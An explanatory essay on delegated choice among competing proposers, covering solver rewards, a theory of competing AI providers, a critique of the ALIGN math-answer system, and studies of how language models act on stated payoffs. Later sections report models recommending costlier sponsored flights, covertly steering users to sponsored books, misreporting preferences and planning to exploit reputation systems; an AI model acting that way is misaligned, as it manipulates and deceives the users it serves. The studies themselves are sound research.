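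CoW DAO also pays solvers for good bids that lose. It puts any reward budget that winners have not claimed into a weekly fund. For each eligible order, bidders receive credit in proportion to the surplus they offered. Bids of 0.1, 0.08, 0.019 and 0.001 ether, for example, earn 50%, 40%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the credit. CoW DAO then multiplies each solver's credit by the share of its winning trades that it completed on time, so a solver that wins nothing all week gets nothing.

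Unlike winner-only pay, this gives a solver that expects to lose an auction a reason to submit a good bid anyway.

Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, examined a December 2025 change to an exchange's rewards. The exchange replaced a fixed cap on rewards with one based on its revenue from the winning solution, which raised the potential reward for large orders. It also introduced a fee of about 0.02% of the amount traded.

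Zhang measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the solvers' market shares and equals 1 when one solver has the whole market. The change in the index rose with order size across the four groups, from −0.086 for orders under $1,000 to +0.085 for orders over $100,000. This ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. It persisted after Zhang removed the largest solver, but the increase for the largest orders shrank to 0.036.

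Zhang found no change in the average price traders received, but the method could reliably detect only changes of about seven basis points or more. It would probably have missed the change in price even if traders had paid the entire new fee. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the reform affected who won large orders than that it left traders no worse off.

### Proposers who care even when they lose

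A proposer may care which answer the principal adopts even when someone else proposed it. A drug company, for instance, gains when a doctor prescribes its drug, whichever adviser recommended it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* studies AI providers with such stakes. In its model, providers the user rejects still gain or lose from what she does, so pay is not winner-only.

Each provider first commits to how its model will behave in conversation. In one version of the game, the user works out how well she would do on average with each model and uses only the best one. She then takes an action, and every provider receives a payoff that depends on that action and the state of the world.

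The weighted-average condition mentioned earlier requires some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, possibly shifted by a constant, to be within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. When this holds, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her in every equilibrium. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so if ε were 0.05, she would lose at most 0.1.

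The bus example shows why. Suppose two contractors both know the two designs, and each has a stake in the city's choice whoever wins.

| Adopted design | City | Contractor A | Contractor B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 90 | 50 | 130 | 90 |
| Reusable | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Contractor A can resell the reusable design, while B makes a competing product and would lose business. If both submitted the reusable design, B could raise its payoff from 60 to 130 by submitting the custom one instead, which the city would adopt. The city therefore gets the custom design in every equilibrium.

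The general proof uses the same idea. If the user were doing much worse than she could with an aligned provider, any provider could behave like an aligned one and she would choose it. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this, so each provider's payoff is at least as high under the current outcome as it would be after the switch. The same must be true of the weighted average of their payoffs. That average nearly equals the user's own payoff, so she cannot be doing much worse.

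The condition fails if the contractors have the same bias. Suppose the reusable design would give A 80 and B 95, while the custom design would give A 50 and B 60, whoever won. Both would submit the reusable design, which they prefer, and neither would want to switch. If only the winner received these amounts, the loser would get nothing and would switch to the custom design to win.

Economists have studied similar competition between biased experts who try to influence one decision-maker. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* discusses a 2020 paper by Ravindran and Cui in which one expert's gain is the other's loss. The experts reveal everything in every equilibrium, but only under a technical condition that can require a different best action for every state of the world. In a 2022 model by Gradwohl and colleagues, the decision-maker listens to only one expert, and competition can again produce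 full disclosure. That result assumes that experts are unsure of one another's preferences and that each has some chance of sharing the decision-maker's. The weighted-average condition doesn't require the experts' interests to be completely opposed, or any expert who might be aligned with the decision-maker.

The paper gives one reason to expect the condition to hold. If providers all aim for the user's payoff but make independent random errors, those errors cancel out on average. But the paper's formula requires many providers. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, 415 providers are enough to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough if the best weights are unequal. Adding providers does not remove an error they all share.

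The experiments test whether such weights exist. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios with a prompt representing the user, then again with 100 reworded prompts representing providers. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider. The reduction was about 75% when average human film ratings were the user's payoff, although a simple average of the providers did worse than the best single one. Weighted combinations also did better in tests with human answers to opinion surveys and nine language models.

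These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the theorem limits the largest error over all actions and states. In the moral scenarios, the user and the providers were also the same model with different prompts, which probably made the user easier to approximate than a real person would be.

The researchers also simulated the game, using payoff tables with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider often helped her considerably. The simulated providers calculated their best responses from the tables, so the simulations do not show whether companies or language models would behave this way.

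Unlike a city judging a finished design, the user has to know how well she would do with each model before choosing one, and then use that model for every later task. The provider must also be unable to change its model afterwards. Otherwise, a company could behave well during a trial, then update its model, and win the user without giving her what the theorem guarantees.

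## Language models as competing proposers

ALIGN, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, applies delegated choice to mathematics questions. Three language models act as proposers, and a fourth acts as the principal. Each question goes through these steps:

1. Each proposer generates candidate answers with a tree search, which explores different sequences of reasoning steps. The search runs 16 times.
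2. A program counts how often each answer appears. An answer's share of the samples is its own payoff.
3. Each proposer submits one candidate, drawn at random from probabilities that the program keeps.
4. The principal ranks the three submissions. First place scores +1, last place scores −1, and second place scores something in between, taken as 0 here.
5. The proposer's reward is its rank score multiplied by the own payoff. The program adds up these rewards and makes candidates with higher totals more likely to be submitted next time.

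Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to 20 times with the same candidates, and the principal then selects the final answer.

In ALIGN, a model's own payoff doesn't represent a conflict of interest. Reaching the same answer in 10 of 16 attempts is some evidence that the answer is right, so the reward combines two indications of correctness. The language models only generate and rank answers, and a formula chooses which to submit. ALIGN therefore tests a way of selecting answers and can't show whether models pursue payoffs of their own.

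### One round in numbers

The formula in step 5 is called exponential weights. The probability of submitting a candidate is proportional to e^(0.1 × its total reward so far), where 0.1 is the learning rate used in the experiments.

Suppose a proposer's 16 samples contain answer A ten times, B four times and C twice. The proposer starts with equal probabilities and submits B, which the principal ranks first. Against the same rivals, A would have ranked last and C second.

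| Answer | Own payoff | Rank score it would have earned | Probability before | After the printed update | After an update using each answer's own rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | −1 | 33.3% | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| B | 0.250 | +1 | 33.3% | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| C | 0.125 | 0 | 33.3% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The printed algorithm multiplies every candidate's payoff by the rank score of the answer the proposer submitted. So when B is submitted and ranks first, A's total rises by 0.625 and B's by only 0.25. B becomes less likely after winning, and A, which would have come last, becomes more likely.

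More rounds don't correct this. Under the printed update, the probabilities depend only on the sum of the proposer's rank scores. They would be 54% for A, 26% for B and 20% for C after 20 first places, and 17%, 36% and 47% after 20 last places. B can never become the most likely submission, however often the principal ranks it first, because the update can only favour the most frequent answer or the least frequent one.

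The proof of Theorem 2 uses the other version, in the last column. The theorem bounds a proposer's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by sticking to one fixed policy. To derive the bound, the proof credits each candidate with what it would have earned against the rivals' actual submissions. The notation in the printed update includes the rivals' submissions, so Zhu and colleagues may have intended this version. But the principal would then have to rank the unsubmitted candidates too, and in their description, proposers learn only the rank of what they submitted. Zhu and colleagues don't say which version produced their results.

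A program that is given only the submitted answer's rank could assign reward to that answer alone, dividing the reward by the probability of submitting it. The regret bound for this standard method grows with the number of candidates, a factor that the bound in Theorem 2 does not have.

Even with the right update, the bound is loose at the scale of the experiments. With three candidates, 20 rounds and a learning rate of 0.1, the proof's formula allows an average regret of 0.57 per round, while no answer in the example can earn more than 0.625.

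Theorem 3 states that the proposers' average policies approach an equilibrium, but its proof makes a more basic error by treating the average payoff over the rounds as the payoff from playing the average policies. Suppose two players each earn 1 when they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and they alternate together between left and right. They earn 1 every round, but their average policies each choose left half the time and right half the time, and two players who followed those policies independently would earn only 1/2 on average. Low regret generally leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated.

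### Proposers that expect to lose

A losing proposer earns zero in the standard model, but in ALIGN the last-place proposer loses an amount equal to its own payoff. It therefore loses less by submitting an answer it rarely generates.

With three proposers, the expected reward is the chance of coming first minus the chance of coming last, multiplied by the proposer's own payoff. Suppose A would come first 20% of the time and last 50% of the time, and C first 10% and last 60%. The expected reward is then −0.3 × 0.625 = −0.188 from A and −0.5 × 0.125 = −0.063 from C. The proposer loses less with C, even though the principal prefers A and the proposer generates A five times as often.

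Changing the scores to 1, 1/2 and 0 would fix this. A would then have an expected reward of 0.219 and C of 0.031.

The negative score also conflicts with the theory's assumption of Pareto-optimal play. Under that assumption, an agent would not submit C when A is better for both sides, but Zhu and colleagues' reward favours C.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1(a) follows directly from the theorem on equal effort by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, in which several proposers can serve the principal at least as well as one proposer with the same total number of candidates. That theorem requires the proposers to share a distribution and payoff function, a condition that three different models, each with its own answer frequencies, don't exactly meet. The paper's introduction states that the improvement is strict, but part (a) allows a tie. Part (a) also shows only that a suitable rule exists,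 and that rule need not be ALIGN's.

Under part (b), the principal gets the first-best if the proposers are willing to give up as much as twice the tolerance in Theorem 6.7, which comes to 1.35 for three proposers. In ALIGN, a proposer's own payoffs are shares that add up to 1, and rank scores run from −1 to 1, so the rewards from two answers cannot differ by more than 1. Even the worst submission is therefore within the tolerance.

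Part (b) also relies on the faulty Lemma 3 about positive correlation, assumes that candidates are generated independently, and calculates the payoff only from winning, without ALIGN's scores for second and last place. Both parts measure success by the principal's valuation, so neither implies that the answers are correct, which is what the experiments measure.

### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues used Mistral, Zephyr and Phi-3-Mini as proposers, small models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They name Qwen2.5-7B as the principal, but list Llama-2-7B in their implementation notes. They tested the models on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and GSM-Hard (the GSM8K problems with larger numbers).

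They compared ALIGN with majority voting over 16 samples and with a simplified version of rStar, in which the principal checks and scores submitted answers. The last two columns of the table show the most accurate proposer before and after the competition. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Run | Test | Majority voting | rStar | ALIGN | Best proposer before | Best proposer after |
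|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | MATH | 13.2 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Main | GSM8K | 62.8 | 57.1 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Main | GSM-Hard | 24.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| Three copies of Mistral | MATH | 13.2 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama-2 as principal | MATH | – | 26.8 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-2 as principal | GSM8K | – | 50.0 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama-2 as principal | GSM-Hard | – | 28.1 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 31.2 |

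ALIGN beat both comparison methods in every run, but in the main run its margins over the better of the two were small, and Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Every MATH percentage in the main run is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions, so ALIGN's 1.8-point lead over rStar would be nine questions. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, close to ALIGN's 1.5-point lead over majority voting. Comparing the methods question by question might be more precise.

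The methods also used different amounts of computation. On GSM8K, the three proposers' tree searches took about 275 model calls and 490,000 generated tokens (pieces of words) per question. The search probably explains most of the large gap on MATH, because each proposer scored about 29–30% before any competition, while majority voting scored 13.2%.

No run isolates the effect of the incentive, which would require giving the same candidates to the same principal with and without the updates. The comparison with rStar comes closest, but its principal scores answers differently, and rStar may not have received the same submissions. The best available evidence is how much each proposer's accuracy changed during the competition. In the main run, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points across the nine combinations of proposer and test. On GSM8K, ALIGN finished about four points above the best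 proposer, whose accuracy had hardly changed, so pooling the three models' answers must account for most of that gain.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the run with three copies of Mistral that neither differences between the models nor the number of candidates alone explains the gains. The run removes differences between the models, except for random sampling. But it doesn't vary the number of candidates, and ALIGN scored only one point higher than the best copy did before the competition.

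They also repeated the tests with Llama-2 as the principal, on 300 questions from each set, and describe ALIGN as robust to the choice of principal. It again beat rStar, by 10.3 points on GSM8K. In all three tests, however, it was less accurate than the best single proposer had been before the competition, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask that model alone. The table for this run also lists Falcon instead of Phi as the third proposer on MATH, although the text describes the same three models. Falcon's accuracy fell from 18.7% to 16.1%.

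### The checks on the assumptions

Zhu and colleagues checked for Pareto-optimal play by counting the problems in which no alternative answer was strictly better for both sides than the proposer's submissions. This was true of between 89% and 98% of problems. The condition is weaker than the one they assume, because it can hold even when an alternative is better for one side and equal for the other. Such ties are common when the proposer's own payoff is a count out of 16.

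The high share is also puzzling. With a learning rate of 0.1, every answer in the earlier example keeps a probability of at least 17% for all 20 rounds. The proposer would therefore almost certainly submit each answer at least once, including any that was worse for both sides. The share could still be high if a problem failed the check only when some alternative beat everything the proposer had submitted.

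The correlation between the principal's values and a proposer's own payoffs, averaged over problems, ranged from 0.16 for Phi on GSM8K to 0.51 for Zephyr on MATH. But on GSM8K, 27% to 34% of problems had no positive correlation, depending on the proposer. A third assumption, that the proposers are symmetric, is based on the models' similar size, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test it directly.

### What a model's own payoff could be

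Outside ALIGN, a model might favour one answer over another because of its training, its developer's revenue or a preference for its own writing.

Training that rewards a model only for being selected, as El and Zou's did, creates no difference in y. Training can create one only if the reward also depends on which answer wins.

Advertising could create such a difference. OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026, that ChatGPT's advertising had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ads that may appear below ChatGPT's responses for users of the free and Go plans. Such ads need not affect the answers themselves, but the conflict is sharper if the developer earns more when the model recommends a particular product.

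*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case. In one task, models chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. According to the paper's figures, as reproduced by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time when given an instruction that only mildly favoured the sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

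*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used much stronger instructions, under which the model's main objective was to steer users to sponsored books without being detected. In two experiments with 2,012 people, active persuasion led many more participants to choose a sponsored book than top placement in search results did, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises. Participants later chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and their choices didn't show a significant loss to them.

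In both studies, a company received the payoff, and the model was given that incentive through its instructions. Neither study had the model compete with a rival that could win by recommending the cheaper flight or a better book. Competition might help if the rivals don't share a sponsor.

A user can also get around the problem by asking to see the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about 30 tokens removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. In delegated-choice terms, a table lets the principal see candidates that the proposer would otherwise have withheld.

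A model's preference for its own writing would matter most when the model is the judge, because it would change which proposer wins. The evidence for such a preference has become weaker. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data on whether models favour text by other models and detected no extra preference for a model's own text. Labels may still affect judgements, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that marking an answer as the judge's own or another's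 can cause bias in either direction.

The order of arrival can have a much larger effect. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), business agents sent proposals to an assistant that chose among them for a customer. Depending on the model, the assistant chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. If the chance of winning depends on speed and barely on x, a proposer has no reason to give up any of its own payoff and does best to send its favourite answer immediately.

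### Whether models act on a payoff they are given

The model of delegated choice assumes that proposers maximise their expected payoff. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether recent language models do this when the task states the payoff. A model could do its own work and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost, k, to find a hidden hazard that threatened a partner. Finding the hazard earned the team a bonus of 1, and the model received a stated share of it. Searching therefore paid the model more only if its share exceeded 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, for example, the share had to be above 45%. The partner's behaviour was scripted, and each model made 3,015 decisions.

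| Model | Looked for the hazard when it would lose 0.05 | When the payoffs were equal | When it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed their private payoffs almost exactly near the boundary, but Fable 5 looked for the hazard in 97.9% of the decisions in which doing so lowered its own payoff. In its written reasons, it sometimes cited the partner's safety. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 correctly identified which action had the higher payoff every time they were asked.

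Opus 4.8's behavior is harder to interpret. It looked in 46.3% of all decisions where looking was privately worse but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was small, so it must have looked more often in some cases where it had more to lose.

These results also do not show that the models have a fixed character. When Malenfant had models play the full game with each other, Fable 5 looked for the hazard 55.6% of the time when looking cost nothing, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. The payoffs were points in a text game, so the models may have followed them more because they were instructed to than because they had any stake in the result. For a principal who uses models as proposers, the behaviour matters more than its cause, but the behaviour may change with the wording or the partner.

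The rules also affect how models behave. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules that assign participants to places based on their stated preferences. Models often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which can reward misreporting. Rules under which honesty is always the best strategy worked even better with models than with people. This is encouraging for Bechtel and Dughmi's private-reporting rule, which has the same property, although the matching study didn't involve delegated choice.

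In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model sellers that earned their own profits were asked about their intentions in a market with a reputation system. All of them planned to exploit the last rounds, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them, but only about 23% planned to exploit the difference between cheap and expensive sales, and 16% planned to exploit the delay before ratings changed. These answers suggest that reputation could keep a proposer to its promise to submit its principal-best candidate, but only while it expects more competitions.

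*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) used a setup closer to winner-only pay. Eight language models and two fixed strategies bid for simulated jobs over 100 rounds. A platform scored each bid by price and reputation, and only agents that won jobs earned money. A lower price raised an agent's chance of winning but reduced what it earned if it won, as in bid shading.

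| Model | Average winning price, as a share of the budget | Share of bids won | Price × share won | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 92.6% | 0.51 | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 58.9% | 0.44 | $703 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.87 | 47.1% | 0.41 | $587 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.86 | 18.6% | 0.16 | $212 |

The fourth column, which is not in the paper, is a rough measure of expected payoff per bid. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 earned similar amounts, GPT-OSS-120B by winning often at low prices and GPT-5 by charging more. Llama 4 Maverick earned less than either fixed strategy, so not every model was good at maximising its payoff. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and spent less time training. Paying them according to the quality of their work made them train more.

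These bidders could choose any price, so this still isn't delegated choice. A direct test would give a model several answers with stated values of x and y and vary the number of rivals. For instance, the model could be given the two candidates from the earlier example, one with x = 0.95 and y = 0.3 and the other with x = 0.90 and y = 0.8, and told that each rival will submit the best of five candidates. A model that maximises its expected payoff should submit the second candidate when there are four proposers and the first when there are five.

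### Proposers that want to beat their rivals

Some models give up part of their own payoff to stay ahead of another model. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight models from 2025 four ways to divide points between themselves and a peer.

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

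A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B, including after the researchers told them whether they were ahead or behind and what the peer had picked. In one case, Claude's stated reason was that B gave both models points and kept Claude slightly ahead.

The experiment's instructions presented the task as an evaluation out of 100 points and required each model to explain its effect on the peer, so a model could reasonably conclude that it was supposed to finish ahead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe the table as having a constant gap between the two scores, but the model trails by two points under A and leads by two under the other options. Their "self-first" measure rises when a model gives up its own points, so their description of Llama 4 Maverick as highly self-interested on that measure means the opposite. They also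 had models rate their own envy on psychological questionnaires, which shows how models write about envy more than how they would act. The models' choices are clearer evidence that, at least with this wording, some models don't simply maximise their own payoff.

In delegated choice, a wish to beat rivals would actually help the principal. Suppose a proposer subtracts β times the winner's payoff from its own result whenever a rival wins. Someone with these preferences would choose B over A in the table if β is above 1/5. If a submission wins with probability W, pays the proposer y, and a winning rival would earn r on average, the proposer's expected result is

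W · y − β · (1 − W) · r = W · (y + β · r) − β · r

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the proposer chooses as if winning brought an extra prize of β · r, like the fixed prize in the bus example.

Suppose the proposer has the same two candidates and faces three rivals. If it cares only about itself, it submits the second candidate. A winning rival earns 0.5 on average. If β is 0.5, the extra prize is 0.25, and W · (y + β · r) is 0.255 for the first candidate and 0.216 for the second. The proposer then submits the first, which the principal prefers.
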